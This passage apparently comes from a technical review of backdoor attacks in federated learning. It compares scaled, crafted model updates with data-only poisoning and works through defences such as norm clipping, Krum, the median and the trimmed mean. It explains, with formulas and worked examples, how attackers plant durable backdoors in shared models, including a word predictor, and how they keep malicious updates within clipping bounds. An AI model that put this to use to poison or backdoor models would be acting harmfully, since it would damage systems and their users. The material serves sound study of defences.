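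For word prediction, the preprint has two conflicting figures for the data-only baseline, 400 clients and 2.5% of clients (2,082 of the 83,293). In the abstract of the 2020 conference version, Bagdasaryan and colleagues repeat that model replacement greatly outperforms data poisoning, but they give no client counts that would resolve the conflict.

Dilution makes 2,082 malicious clients a more plausible figure than 400. With 400, the server would select malicious clients about 48 times over 100 rounds, and each contribution would have a weight of about a hundredth. Even if honest clients' updates did not counteract the backdoor, that would be fewer than the 69 contributions it needs to draw level in the green-car illustration. With 2,082, the server would select malicious clients about 250 times, reaching 69 contributions after about 28 rounds. The illustration's numbers are invented and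 a word predictor may behave differently, so this is only a reason to lean toward a ratio of 250 rather than 50.

The other figure, eight clients for 50% average success with scaled updates, also needs a caveat. With eight malicious clients among 83,293 and 100 clients selected per round, there is a 38% chance that the server selects none of the eight in 100 rounds. Even if the backdoor worked perfectly from the first malicious update onward and never faded, average success over the 100 rounds would be only about 36%, because in a typical run the first malicious update comes late or not at all. The reported average of 50% therefore suggests a lucky draw, or some detail of the selection that Bagdasaryan and colleagues do not describe. The scaled attack clearly needed far fewer clients than the data-only one, but the exact ratio is much less certain than either version makes it look.

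### How strong were the data-only baselines?

A ratio like this depends as much on the weaker attack as on the stronger one, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave their baseline attacker more control than a data-only attacker has. They list one set of training settings for all attacker-controlled clients and none specifically for the baseline, so the baseline clients apparently trained with the attacker's settings.

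Control over the training settings may have made the unscaled attack weaker, because Bagdasaryan and colleagues chose those settings for an update that they would scale afterwards. Adding up the learning rates of all a client's passes gives a crude measure of how far it can move the model. In the image experiments, the sum is 0.2 for an honest client and 0.111 for a malicious one, whose learning rate fell tenfold after every second pass. Scaling makes up for the smaller update, but without it, a malicious client that kept the honest settings might have moved the model nearly twice as far as one that used the attack settings.

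In the word-prediction experiments, by contrast, malicious clients trained about twice as much as honest ones by the same crude measure. They used a tenth of the honest learning rate, but they made ten passes instead of two and trained on 1,000 sentences, about four times as many as the average user had. Poisoned data could still do more, since an attacker may be able to add more data to its client. The image result, 1% against 20%, may overstate the gap because malicious clients there trained less than honest ones, but the word-prediction baseline has no such obvious handicap.

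The attacks also differed in coordination. When the server selected several malicious clients in one round, those sending crafted updates split a single backdoored model among themselves, so their updates added up to exactly one replacement. The baseline clients each trained and sent their own model. A data-only attacker could have coordinated what its clients trained on, but the baseline was not designed to do so.

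### One sandal, a thousand times

Bhagoji and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, but on a narrower kind of attack. Their attacker wanted the shared model to misclassify one Fashion-MNIST picture of a sandal as a sneaker. This targeted attack only loosely fits the definition of a backdoor, because it has no trigger and targets a single picture rather than a category of inputs. Ten clients with similar data took part in every round, and one of them was malicious.

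In the crafted attack, the attacker trained on the false label and multiplied the resulting update by ten. By round 3 the shared model classified the sandal as a sneaker with 0.93 confidence, while its accuracy on other pictures converged normally. Bhagoji and colleagues also tried accounting for the averaging during training instead of multiplying the update afterwards. This took about four times as long as honest training and succeeded in only four of ten rounds.

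In the data-only attack, the malicious client added up to 1,000 copies of the sandal, labeled as a sneaker, to its training data. The copies were identical in one version, and each had a little random noise in another. Neither version affected how the shared model classified the sandal. The paper reports no changes to the client's training settings, so this is a proper data-only baseline. The data-only and direct update attacks used the same client and the same target.

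In ordinary centralised training, about 50 poisoned samples had been enough for such an attack, so its complete failure with 1,000 is striking. Dilution alone is a poor explanation, because each update had a weight of a tenth. By the illustration's arithmetic, about seven contributions should have been enough, and the federation ran for up to 40 rounds. The choice of target probably explains much of the failure. The sandal came from the same distribution as everyone's training data, and the nine honest clients held thousands of correctly labeled sandals that resembled it, so $b$ in the rough model was about as large as it can be. The 1,000 copies were also only about a sixth of the 6,000 images that each client held, though the paper's introduction describes the number as comparable to a client's own data.

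Bhagoji and colleagues conclude that mislabeled data is much less effective than crafted updates in federated learning generally. Their experiment supports this for inputs that are well represented in honest clients' data. It provides no evidence about patterns absent from that data, which an attacker who can only poison data would choose if given the choice.

Scaling causes problems when the malicious training is careless, because multiplying a whole update also multiplies its effects on the rest of the model's behaviour. Bhagoji and colleagues therefore boosted only the part trained on the false label. When they tried to plant ten false classifications instead of one, the simple boosted attack lowered the model's general accuracy. They avoided the loss by alternating between boosted training on the false labels and ordinary training on correct data.

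### What control of training buys besides size

A hundredfold update is easy to spot if the server looks at individual updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore built the avoidance of detection into training. Their method, constrain-and-scale, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$$

before scaling. Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss on a mixture of correct and backdoor examples, so it covers both the main task and the backdoor. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$ measures how abnormal the model would look to the server, for example by its distance from the current shared model, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. The method assumes that the attacker knows what the server measures.

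The penalty helps the attacker only if the server checks updates, which it does not do under plain averaging. Bhagoji and colleagues considered a server that rejects any update which, applied alone, gives a model more than ten points less accurate than the other clients' combined updates do. Their simple boosted attack would have failed this check in every round. When they added terms for accuracy on correct data and for closeness to the other clients' earlier updates, the malicious update passed in 10 of 15 rounds. A data-only client cannot add such terms, but it needs them less because the prescribed training program produces an update of ordinary size.

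A backdoor is harder to keep in the shared model than to insert, because honest clients go on training after the attacker has left. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had their attacker train with a lower learning rate than honest clients, to find a backdoored model close to the current shared one. As a side effect, in the image experiments the backdoor's success rate fell soon after the attack and then rose again without any further malicious updates. Their explanation is that most models near the attacker's do not contain the backdoor, so the first honest steps lead away from it, but the shared model has already moved in the backdoor's direction and tends to converge to a backdoored model again. A higher learning rate avoids the dip but makes the update look more unusual.

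Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that Bhagoji and colleagues' boosting makes the shared model forget the false label quickly, so the attacker has to take part in every round. Bhagoji and colleagues reply in effect that boosting a whole update fails before the model has converged. Each group's results give some support to the other's argument. In Bhagoji and colleagues' runs with 100 clients and a tenth of them selected per round, the boosted attack lost its effect in some rounds without the malicious client. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction runs, backdoors inserted in the earliest rounds faded quickly.

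*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) uses a different method to make a backdoor last. It starts from the observation that most of the length of a combined honest update lies in a small number of weights. Honest training keeps rewriting those weights, so a backdoor that depends on them is unlikely to last. Like every client, the malicious client downloads the shared model, so it can see which weights changed most in the previous round. It avoids changing those weights and stores the backdoor in the others.

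*Neurotoxin: Durable Backdoors in Federated Learning* measured how many rounds a backdoor kept at least 50% success after the last malicious update. For a word predictor trained on Reddit, an ordinary crafted attack fell below 50% after 11 rounds, while Neurotoxin stayed above 50% for 67. Neurotoxin's advantage was larger with more common triggers, where the ordinary attack faded sooner. With a three-word phrase as the trigger, the ordinary attack lasted 78 rounds and Neurotoxin 123, compared with 32 and 122 for a single common word.

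This comparison is only indirect evidence of how much writing the update directly adds, because both attacks used crafted updates. A client that trains as instructed changes whichever weights its data affect, so it can avoid the weights that other clients change most only by picking rare inputs, as the edge-case attack does. Control over individual weights therefore helps most with common triggers, where an attacker who controls only the data is weakest.

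The numbers may not apply to plain averaging, for two reasons. In all these experiments, the server limited the size of each update, so the attacker could not replace the model in one step and took part in at least 40 rounds. In *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) also tried an adaptation of Neurotoxin without such a limit and found it did worse than a plain single attacker. They warn that their version may fall short of the tuned original.

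The attacker can also plan for honest clients' future updates, as the attack in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) does during malicious training. When 100 of 20,000 contributions were malicious, all of them in the first 500 rounds, the attack's success rate was 60% at the end of training, compared with 20% for the baseline attack. This comparison, too, is between crafted attacks.

### Splitting a trigger among clients

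An attacker who controls several clients can divide a backdoor trigger among them. In *DBA* (distributed backdoor attack), Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) cut a pixel trigger into four pieces, had each of four malicious clients train on one piece, and presented the whole trigger when the model was in use. They reported that this attack was stronger, more persistent and harder to detect than having a single client train on the whole trigger. The attack became a standard test for defences.

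An attacker can split a trigger among four clients by changing only their training data, without controlling their updates. Each client stamps its piece of the trigger on some of its own images and relabels them. The best-known version of DBA also scales its updates, so it is easy to attribute the effect of scaling to the split.

Lian and colleagues found that the original comparison was also confounded because it set four attackers against one, so the split attack had more malicious updates as well as a divided trigger. None of the nineteen studies of distributed backdoors they reviewed had compared a split trigger with the same clients using the whole one. They then ran that comparison in 875 simulated runs on image data. Going from one attacker to several raised the attack success rate in every configuration, by between 7.5 and 83.4 percentage points on average. With the same clients and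 equal tuning, the effect of splitting the trigger ranged from a 16.5-point loss to an 18.5-point gain, depending largely on how far apart the pieces were.

They also repeated the scaled version on CIFAR-10, with each malicious update large enough to replace the model. Every variant reached between 90% and 98% success after the last malicious update, including a single client that attacked once. After 100 honest rounds, the success rate was 8.5 points higher for four clients with a split trigger than for the single attack, and 22.8 points higher for four clients with the whole trigger. One client that attacked four times came within 6.1 points of the four clients with the whole trigger. Repetition accounts for most of DBA's advantage, and one client can repeat an attack as long as the server keeps selecting it.

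### What newer experiments add

Lian and colleagues' most useful evidence on the capability gap comes from a set of runs that they did not design to measure it. In their main experiments, the malicious clients did not scale their updates. Four of 100 clients were malicious, the server averaged ten clients per round, and training started from a model that honest clients had already trained. The four malicious clients either went through the ordinary random selection for 200 rounds or took part in every round for 20 rounds. Both schedules give about 80 malicious updates.

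With the whole trigger, 57 of the 60 models assigned at least 80% of stamped images to the attacker's class. Forty of the 60 were trained on handwritten digits or small pictures of clothing, and their malicious clients made two passes over their data, as honest clients did. At most three of these 40 models failed, so poisoned data alone, on 4% of clients, nearly always planted the backdoor. On CIFAR-10 the malicious clients made six passes, but an attacker who controls only the data can't set the number of passes. None of the settings tested in the preliminary runs on CIFAR-10 reached 90%.

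Poisoned data failed to plant a pixel pattern in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, which is compatible with this result. In the newer runs, each update had a weight of a tenth instead of a hundredth, and under random selection the attack lasted twice as long. The clothing and digit datasets are also easier to poison than CIFAR-10. When the server averages updates with a weight of a tenth each, poisoned data alone can plant a trigger that no honest client contradicts, given enough rounds.

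The scaled runs show that the crafted update still adds something in that setting. On CIFAR-10, one scaled update from one client achieved at least 90% success immediately, while about 80 unscaled updates from four clients, each trained for longer than the server prescribed, did not reliably reach 90%. The comparison is not matched, because the schedules and other settings differed between the two sets of runs.

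A matched test from 2025 or 2026, with the same clients, trigger and selection, is hard to find. The 2025 benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues does not include one, because its update-poisoning attacks all target general accuracy. The older finding has become a rule of thumb. In their 2026 review, Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues report that poisoning by false labels can be largely ineffective in federated learning because aggregation dilutes it. That is true for a single round, a small weight or a target that honest clients know well, but Lian and colleagues' unscaled runs suggest the opposite for a rare trigger, a weight of one tenth and a few hundred rounds.

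## Does limiting the size of updates close the gap?

Under plain averaging, a crafted update gets most of its advantage from its size, so limiting size removes most of that advantage. How much remains depends on where the server sets the limit and how well the attacker crafts updates within it.

The limit usually applies to an update's length, or norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Under norm bounding, the server chooses a threshold $M$ and replaces each client's update $\Delta_i$ with

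$$\tilde{\Delta}_i = \frac{\Delta_i}{\max\left(1,\ \|\Delta_i\|/M\right)}$$

The server can shrink any update longer than a threshold $M$ to length $M$ while keeping its direction, which is called clipping, or it can discard the update. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, treat the two as equivalent because they assume that the attacker knows the threshold and never exceeds it. That assumption is fair for some systems, such as the design that Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested, in which the server sends the threshold to every participant.

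A common variant adds a small amount of random Gaussian noise to the weights after clipping. Both steps come from differential privacy, a way of training that puts a mathematical limit on how much a model can reveal about any one participant. Sun and colleagues add much less noise than a useful privacy guarantee requires, only enough to disturb a backdoor, and call the result weak differential privacy.

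### From a hundredfold advantage to a twofold one

Suppose, for illustration, that the server clips updates to a maximum length of $M = 2$ and that an honest client's update has length 1. A client that trains as instructed on mislabeled green cars also sends an update of length 1. Another malicious client trains a backdoored model, which also gives an update of length 1, then multiplies that update by 100. The server leaves the first two updates unchanged and shortens the third to length 2, so the crafted update is twice as long as the one from mislabeled data instead of 100 times as long.

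In the earlier green-car illustration, a client's training moved the car 10 points toward bird, and averaging gave each update a weight of a hundredth. If that 10-point shift corresponds to an update of length 1, clipping has these effects:

| Malicious update | Length sent | Length after clipping | Shift in the shared model without clipping | Shift with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabeled data, trained as instructed | 1 | 1 | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
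| Crafted and scaled by 100 | 100 | 2 | 10 points | 0.2 points |

Bird starts 5 points behind car, so one clipped update cannot plant the backdoor. The attacker would need 50 malicious clients in the same round to match what one client did before clipping, and this federation selects only ten per round. The attacker therefore has to spread the attack over many rounds, as the data-only attacker does.

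Over many rounds, though, the crafted attack's advantage is more than twofold. The mislabeled client's update shrinks as the shared model learns the false label, and its length is only 0.5 by the time bird's score equals car's. An attacker who writes the update directly can stretch it to length 2 every time. If honest clients' updates do not counteract the backdoor, bird's score reaches car's after 25 crafted contributions or 69 data-only ones. A 3-point lead for bird, which means a probability of about 95%, takes 40 crafted contributions or 161 data-only ones.

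A client that can alter only its training data can narrow this difference by using more mislabeled examples, which makes its update larger. The threshold then limits both attackers' updates to the same maximum size.

Lowering the threshold restricts the attacker more, but it also clips the updates of honest clients with unusual data. One compromise is to base the threshold on the lengths of honest updates. *FTA* (2023), which proposes a backdoor attack with flexible triggers, reports a test in which the server dropped the longest and shortest updates of each round and used the average length of the rest as that round's bound. This weakened earlier attacks on three image datasets but not on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer. At round 10, honest updates had a length of about 1.2 on FEMNIST and 0.3 on the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST, so the bound was much looser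 on FEMNIST. A threshold that is normal for honest clients can therefore still be high enough for a backdoor, depending on how long an update the backdoor needs.

### Training inside the limit

A size limit still lets an attacker who writes the update choose its direction. The simplest way to make the update as large as the limit allows is to train a backdoored model $X$ without any constraint and then multiply its update by $S/\|X-G^t\|$, where $S$ is the largest length the server permits. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this train-and-scale. They found that, against servers that check only size, it worked better than adding a penalty for abnormality during training.

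Train-and-scale has a weakness when the threshold is tight. The clipped update moves the shared model only a short way toward $X$, and the models along that path may not contain the backdoor. Projected training looks instead for the best backdoored model that is close enough to survive clipping. Let $\beta$ be the factor needed to undo averaging. In the version that Sun and colleagues use, the attacker does the following:

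1. It trains from the shared model on a mixture of backdoor examples and correctly labeled ones.
2. If the result is farther than $M/\beta$ from the shared model, it pulls the result straight back until the distance is exactly $M/\beta$.
3. It trains again from that point, and repeats both steps several times.
4. It multiplies the final update by $\beta$ and sends it.

The update's length is now at most $M$, so the server does not clip it. Model replacement is still possible under norm bounding, but only if the replacement lies close to the current model. With 30 clients of similar size per round, as in the experiments of Sun and colleagues, $\beta$ is about 30, so with a threshold of 3, the attacker must fit its backdoor within a distance of 0.1 of the current model.

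A client that trains as instructed cannot do this. The gradients of its examples determine the direction of its update, and part of the update's length goes to learning the main task.

The attacker can also choose a direction that honest training is unlikely to reverse. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* does this by simulating the rounds that will follow the attack. The malicious client uses its own clean data to imitate other clients, works out the shared models $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$ that would result over the next $k$ rounds, and adjusts its update $\theta_{\text{mal}}$ to minimise

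$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(D_b,\theta_i)+\mathcal{L}(D_c,\theta_i)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss on the backdoor examples $D_b$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary loss on clean data $D_c$. For CIFAR-10, the attacker simulated nine rounds.

The baseline was an ordinary backdoored update scaled to the largest permitted length. Both attackers faced the same norm bound, so the difference in their success comes from the direction of their updates. The server selected the attacker in 100 random rounds of the first 500 on CIFAR-10 and on Sentiment140, a collection of tweets, and in 50 on Reddit. The table gives attack success after the last malicious update, averaged over five runs.

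| Task | Scaled to the bound | Planned for later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, split unevenly among clients | 47.6% | 73.8% |
| CIFAR-10, split evenly | 59.4% | 80.6% |
| Reddit word prediction | 11.0% | 31.3% |
| Sentiment140 | 26.9% | 29.9% |

Planning added only 4 points on the unevenly split CIFAR-10 data when the attacker took part in every round of a continuous attack. On that data, planning helps most when the attacker cannot repair its backdoor every round.

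This persistence depends partly on how malicious clients cooperate. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, tested Neurotoxin, which stores the backdoor in weights that honest clients rarely change, and a similar method called Chameleon. Both worked less well when the malicious clients held different data. Each client then picked a different set of weights, and together they covered more of the weights that honest training rewrites. The test used plain averaging, but the same problem would presumably arise under norm bounding, which limits what one client can do by itself.

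### Clipping handwritten digits

Sun and colleagues ran the experiment that made norm bounding a standard defense against backdoors. They trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with about 100 images each and 30 clients per round. The backdoor made the model read the 7s of chosen writers as 1s. The main tests targeted 30 writers, or about 300 images. Other clients had correctly labeled 7s, including some from the targeted writers, so their training directly opposed the backdoor, unlike in the image tests of Bagdasaryan and colleagues.

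Malicious clients made up 3.3% or 0.33% of all clients, about 112 or 11 people. In one version of the attack, a malicious client took part at regular intervals, either every round or every tenth round. In the other, the server selected clients at random. Attacks at regular intervals did slightly better. Without a defence, success depended mostly on the malicious fraction and fell off once that fraction dropped below 1%.

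The threshold test used the stronger setting, with one malicious client in every round and projected training to keep its update within the bound. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had lengths below 2. A threshold of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of main-task accuracy. A threshold of 5 did not stop it, but also adding noise reduced its success without hurting overall accuracy much. Sun and colleagues give the noise as 0.025 but call this the variance in one place and the standard deviation in another. At a threshold of 10, the backdoor became harder to plant as the attacker targeted more writers.

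The difference between thresholds of 3 and 5 is small, and an operator who does not know which backdoor to expect has no clear way to choose. Sun and colleagues say they offer no recipe for setting the threshold or the noise. They also suspect a stronger attack exists, because an attacker could search directly for the worst update of the permitted length or plan across several rounds. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* later presented an attack planned across several rounds.

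This experiment did not include a data-only attacker, so it does not measure the gap. It shows that clipping can stop an attacker who submits crafted updates in every round, at least when the backdoor contradicts honest clients' data.

### Clipping word predictions

Bagdasaryan and colleagues had tested clipping with noise on word prediction and viewed it less favourably. They selected 1,000 clients per round, clipped each update and added Gaussian noise to the average. The malicious clients used train-and-scale to stay within the bound. The researchers measured success immediately after a single round of attack, whereas their main experiments averaged it over 100 rounds.

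The attack still worked for some backdoors when the attacker controlled at least 50 clients, or 5% of the round. Its success depended heavily on the trigger sentence. The test of different noise levels left out five of the ten trigger sentences because their backdoored models were farther from the shared model than the clipping bound of 15. For the other five, noise hindered the attack less than clipping did, and the attack still reached a 25% success rate with noise of 0.1.

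For a random sample of 1,000 clients to include 50 malicious ones on average, an attacker would need to control about 5% of all clients, or some 4,200 of the 83,293 Reddit users. Without clipping, eight clients were enough for 50% average success. The measures differ, so a ratio between these figures would not mean much, but clipping clearly stopped the attacker from planting a backdoor with a few clients in one round.

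The thresholds and noise levels that defeated the attack also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task. This seems to conflict with the digit experiment, where accuracy hardly fell. I think the tasks explain much of the difference. Recognising digits is easy, and a threshold of 3 barely changed honest updates, whereas the word-prediction model trains on the varied language of thousands of people.

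 The two results also used different noise and numbers of clients, so this explanation is only a likely one.

Later tests on text gave results between these two. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), limiting update size to 10 on Reddit comments still left three backdoors with success rates of about 62%, 60% and 70%. Adding noise lowered the first two to 57% and 55%. On Sentiment140, a limit of 15 left a backdoor success rate of 43%, which noise lowered to 35%. Clipping with a little noise helped in each case but did not come close to removing any of the backdoors.

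### Both attacks under the same limit

Dao and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. In their benchmark, the attacker controlled 10% of clients and tried to make the model assign images with a stamped pattern to a chosen class. In the scaled attack, malicious clients took part in one round and used model replacement. In the data-poisoning attack, which ran over 300 rounds, any malicious client the server selected stamped and relabeled 20 of every 64 training images. The table gives attack success averaged over 30 rounds.

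| Attack | Dataset | Plain averaging | Norm bounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled update, one round | CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| Mislabeled data, 300 rounds | CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 48.9% |
| Scaled update, one round | Handwritten characters | 87.6% | 0.5% |
| Mislabeled data, 300 rounds | Handwritten characters | 65.2% | 66.9% |

Norm bounding eliminated the scaled attack but barely affected the attack that used mislabeled data. Without an attack, it lowered main-task accuracy from 74.8% under plain averaging to 73.3%, the smallest loss among the seven aggregation defences in that comparison.

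Norm bounding reverses the order of the two attacks, but this doesn't mean that mislabeled data is the stronger attack under the bound. An attacker who writes its own updates directly could have copied the data-poisoning clients for 300 rounds and achieved the same 48.9%. The scaled attack failed because it had only one round and ignored the bound. Dao and colleagues did not run projected training, or any other crafted attack designed for the bound, over the same 300 rounds. Their threat model also lets malicious clients change their training settings, so the data-poisoning clients may have had slightly more control than attackers who can only change their data.

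Data attacks can use stronger triggers than a fixed stamp. Two of the attacks in the benchmark, A3FL and IBA, use the shared model to design a trigger that it already tends to misclassify. Under norm bounding on CIFAR-10, A3FL's success rate fell only from 96.9% to 90.0%, and IBA's stayed at 100%. Part of this success comes from the trigger itself rather than a backdoor, since Dao and colleagues found that such triggers could fool the model up to 60% of the time before any malicious client had poisoned it.

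In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, a mixed group of seven targeted attacks on handwritten digits had an average success rate of 76.7% under plain averaging and 75.6% under norm bounding. Against untargeted attacks, norm bounding raised average accuracy from 62.4% to 77.9%. Limiting the size of updates appears to help more against attacks that aim for general damage than against those that aim for a narrow change.

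At equal malicious fractions, a gap probably remains, though neither benchmark measures it. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* tested a planned attack on unevenly split CIFAR-10, with the attacker sending 2% of the updates during the attack period. The planned attack beat an update scaled to the maximum permitted length by 26 points. The gap was therefore at least 26 points if mislabeled data would have done no better than the scaled update, which seems likely but was not tested. At the 10% malicious fraction used by Dao and colleagues, the fixed stamp reached 48.9%, so a crafted update could have added at most about 51 points, and it could not have improved on IBA at all.

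## Do rules that discard outlying updates narrow the gap or widen it?

Norm bounding checks the length of each update separately. Some other aggregation rules compare a round's updates with one another and discard those far from the rest, or give them little weight. These rules work well against a crafted update that is a hundred times too long. But a client that writes its own update can also place it close to the others, while a client that trains as instructed on false labels has little control over where its update lands. Krum, the best known of these rules, widens the gap for this reason. The median and the trimmed mean seem to narrow it, though most of the evidence on them concerns untargeted attacks.

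### Five rules

Suppose the server receives $m$ updates $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_m$ in a round and expects at most $c$ of them to be malicious.

Krum scores each update by its distance from its nearest neighbours. If $N_i$ is the set of the $m-c-2$ other updates closest to $\Delta_i$, the score is

$$s_i = \sum_{j\in N_i}\|\Delta_i-\Delta_j\|^2$$

Under Krum, the server applies only the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates, typically $m-c$ of them.

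The coordinate-wise median treats each weight of the model separately. The server sorts the $m$ values that the clients propose for a weight and takes the middle one. The trimmed mean also works weight by weight, but drops the $c$ largest and $c$ smallest values and averages the others. With the sorted values written $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(m)}$, the result is

$$\frac{1}{m-2c}\sum_{i=c+1}^{m-c}x_{(i)}$$

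The geometric median works on whole updates. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$\arg\min_{z}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|\Delta_i-z\|$$

Because the distances are not squared, an update a thousand units away affects the result no more than one ten units away.

Krum, the median and the trimmed mean come with mathematical guarantees if $c$ is small enough and the loss function has a convenient shape. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) points out that these guarantees ignore constant factors, which can make a large difference to a real model's error rate. The guarantees also concern convergence and general accuracy, so they offer little protection against backdoors, since a model with a backdoor has usually converged and is accurate on ordinary inputs.

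### Seven updates on a line

An invented example shows how the rules differ. Each update is a single number, the points by which it would move a green car toward "bird". Five honest clients send −4, −2, 0, 1 and 2. Two malicious clients send the same value, which is 100 (a scaled update), 10 (an update from mislabeled data) or 1.9 (an update crafted to sit among the honest ones). The server expects two malicious clients, so Krum sums each update's squared distances to its three nearest neighbours, and the trimmed mean drops the two highest and two lowest values.

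| Both malicious clients send | Plain averaging | Krum | Multi-Krum | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28.1 | 0 | −0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 0 | −0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.0 |

When the malicious clients send 10, the honest update 0 has the lowest Krum score. Its three nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 2, so it scores $1+4+4=9$, while each malicious update scores $0+64+81=145$. When the malicious clients send 1.9, each of their updates is at distance 0 from the other malicious update and 0.1 and 0.9 from the nearest honest ones. Its score of 0.82 is then the lowest, so Krum applies a malicious update in full.

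Suppose bird starts 5 points behind car, as in the earlier illustration, and the honest updates are the same in every round. Under plain averaging, the scaled updates put bird ahead in one round, and the mislabeled data does so in three. Under Krum, the crafted updates take three rounds, but the mislabeled data never succeeds because the server always discards the updates trained on it. Krum therefore widens the gap, even though it slows the stronger attack.

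With the median, by contrast, scaling and careful placement gain nothing. The median of the five honest updates is 0, and adding any two malicious values of 1 or more moves it to 1. All three attacks therefore take five rounds to draw level. The geometric median gives the same result here because in one dimension it is the ordinary median.

A real update has millions of weights, and an attacker who writes the update directly can shift every one of them in the direction that helps the attack. Mislabeled data shifts some weights a lot and leaves others near their honest values, so the crafted attack keeps some advantage even when the server aggregates by median.

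### Why Krum prefers a short crafted update

Assume that honest updates all have length $r$ and are perpendicular to one another, which is roughly true near convergence. The squared distance between two honest updates is then $r^2 + r^2 = 2r^2$. A malicious update of length $q$ that is perpendicular to all of them lies at a squared distance of $r^2 + q^2$ from each. If $q$ is smaller than $r$, the malicious update is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another, so Krum selects it. If $q = r/2$, its score is $1.25r^2$ per neighbour, compared with $2r^2$ for an honest update.

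By this argument, a single malicious client could get its update selected in a round of any size. In practice, honest updates vary in length and share some common direction, so the attacker may need a few clients whose updates are close to one another. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this with 1,000 participants in a single round of word prediction. The attacker trained a backdoored model close to the current shared model and submitted it for every client it controlled. Krum chose that model with high probability even when the attacker controlled a tiny fraction of the participants.

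The attacker did not need to scale its update, and the backdoor only had to fit within a short distance of the current model. Multi-Krum, however, averages the updates it keeps, so the attacker has to scale its update while keeping it close to the shared model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that this is feasible but report no separate test of it.

The same formula predicts rejection for a client that only falsifies its data. Mislabeled examples produce large gradients, which tend to make the update longer than an honest one. With $q = 1.5r$ the score is $3.25r^2$ per neighbour, the worst in the round. The client can shorten its update by holding fewer examples, but the shorter update also carries less of the backdoor, and the client cannot choose length and direction independently. Bagdasaryan and colleagues did not run their data-only baseline under Krum, so their test shows how easily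 a crafted update gets through but does not measure the gap.

Median-based aggregation can protect against model replacement, but it can also lower accuracy when there is no attack. A word predictor trained this way with no attacker reached a test accuracy of 16.2%, compared with 19.3% under averaging. The median discards what unusual clients have learned, and in word prediction most clients are unusual in some way.

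### A little in every weight

An attacker who wants to get past the median or the trimmed mean can also stay within the honest range. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg introduced this approach in *A Little Is Enough* (2019). As Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, summarise it, the attacker computes the mean $\mu_j$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the honest values for each weight $j$, and every malicious client sends

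$$\mu_j \pm z\,\sigma_j$$

with the sign that suits the attack and a factor $z$ of at most 1. No single value stands out. The summary assumes that the attacker can observe the honest updates, which a real attacker would have to estimate from its own clients' data.

Such small shifts matter because all the malicious clients make the same ones. Take 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and suppose that the 80 honest values for some weight follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the malicious clients all send values a little above the honest mean, the median moves up to $0.32\sigma$, where 50 of the honest values (62.5%) lie below it. Any malicious value above $0.32\sigma$ has the same effect, so the attacker can send one that looks ordinary. Under plain averaging, 20 malicious values of $0.32\sigma$ would move the result by $0.06\sigma$. The median therefore limits the damage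 from very large updates, but it gives this small one about five times the effect it would have under averaging.

The trimmed mean is vulnerable to a similar attack even when the server removes every malicious value. If the 20 malicious clients send values above the honest maximum, the server drops all of them, but it also drops the 20 lowest honest values. The average of the remaining 60 honest values is $0.42\sigma$ too high.

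In both cases the shift is proportional to $\sigma$, the spread of the honest values, and heterogeneity increases that spread. In the seven-client example, doubling all the honest updates would let the attacker send 3.8 instead of 1.9 under Krum. Heterogeneity can also help an attacker who controls only data. If the honest updates were five times as spread out, from −20 to 10, Krum would accept the mislabeled update of 10 unchanged. For label flipping, there is a proof that plain averaging can outperform these rules when clients' data differ enough.

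### Rare inputs against five defences

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the edge-case attack, has the most useful comparison for backdoors. Its data-only attackers had the same goal as those that poisoned updates directly, and they trained with exactly the same settings as honest clients, unlike the baseline in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments.

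For CIFAR-10, the attacker collected photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which the dataset does not contain, and labeled them as trucks. For a tweet sentiment classifier, the attacker labeled positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. The image task had 200 clients and the tweet task had 1,948. In both, ten clients were selected per round, and one malicious client took part in every tenth round.

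Wang and colleagues compared three attacks:

- The data-only attacker mixed the mislabeled inputs with ordinary ones and trained as instructed.
- The projected attacker used projected training on the same mixture to stay within a chosen distance of the shared model.
- The scaled attacker combined projected training, within a much smaller distance, with model replacement.

The paper leaves the scaled attack out of the Krum test, where scaling would not help. It plots success over the rounds instead of tabulating final rates, so the comparison shows which attacks got through but not how many points apart they were.

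| Rule | Data-only attack, images | Data-only attack, tweets | Projected attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping by norm | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Geometric median | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Multi-Krum | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded |
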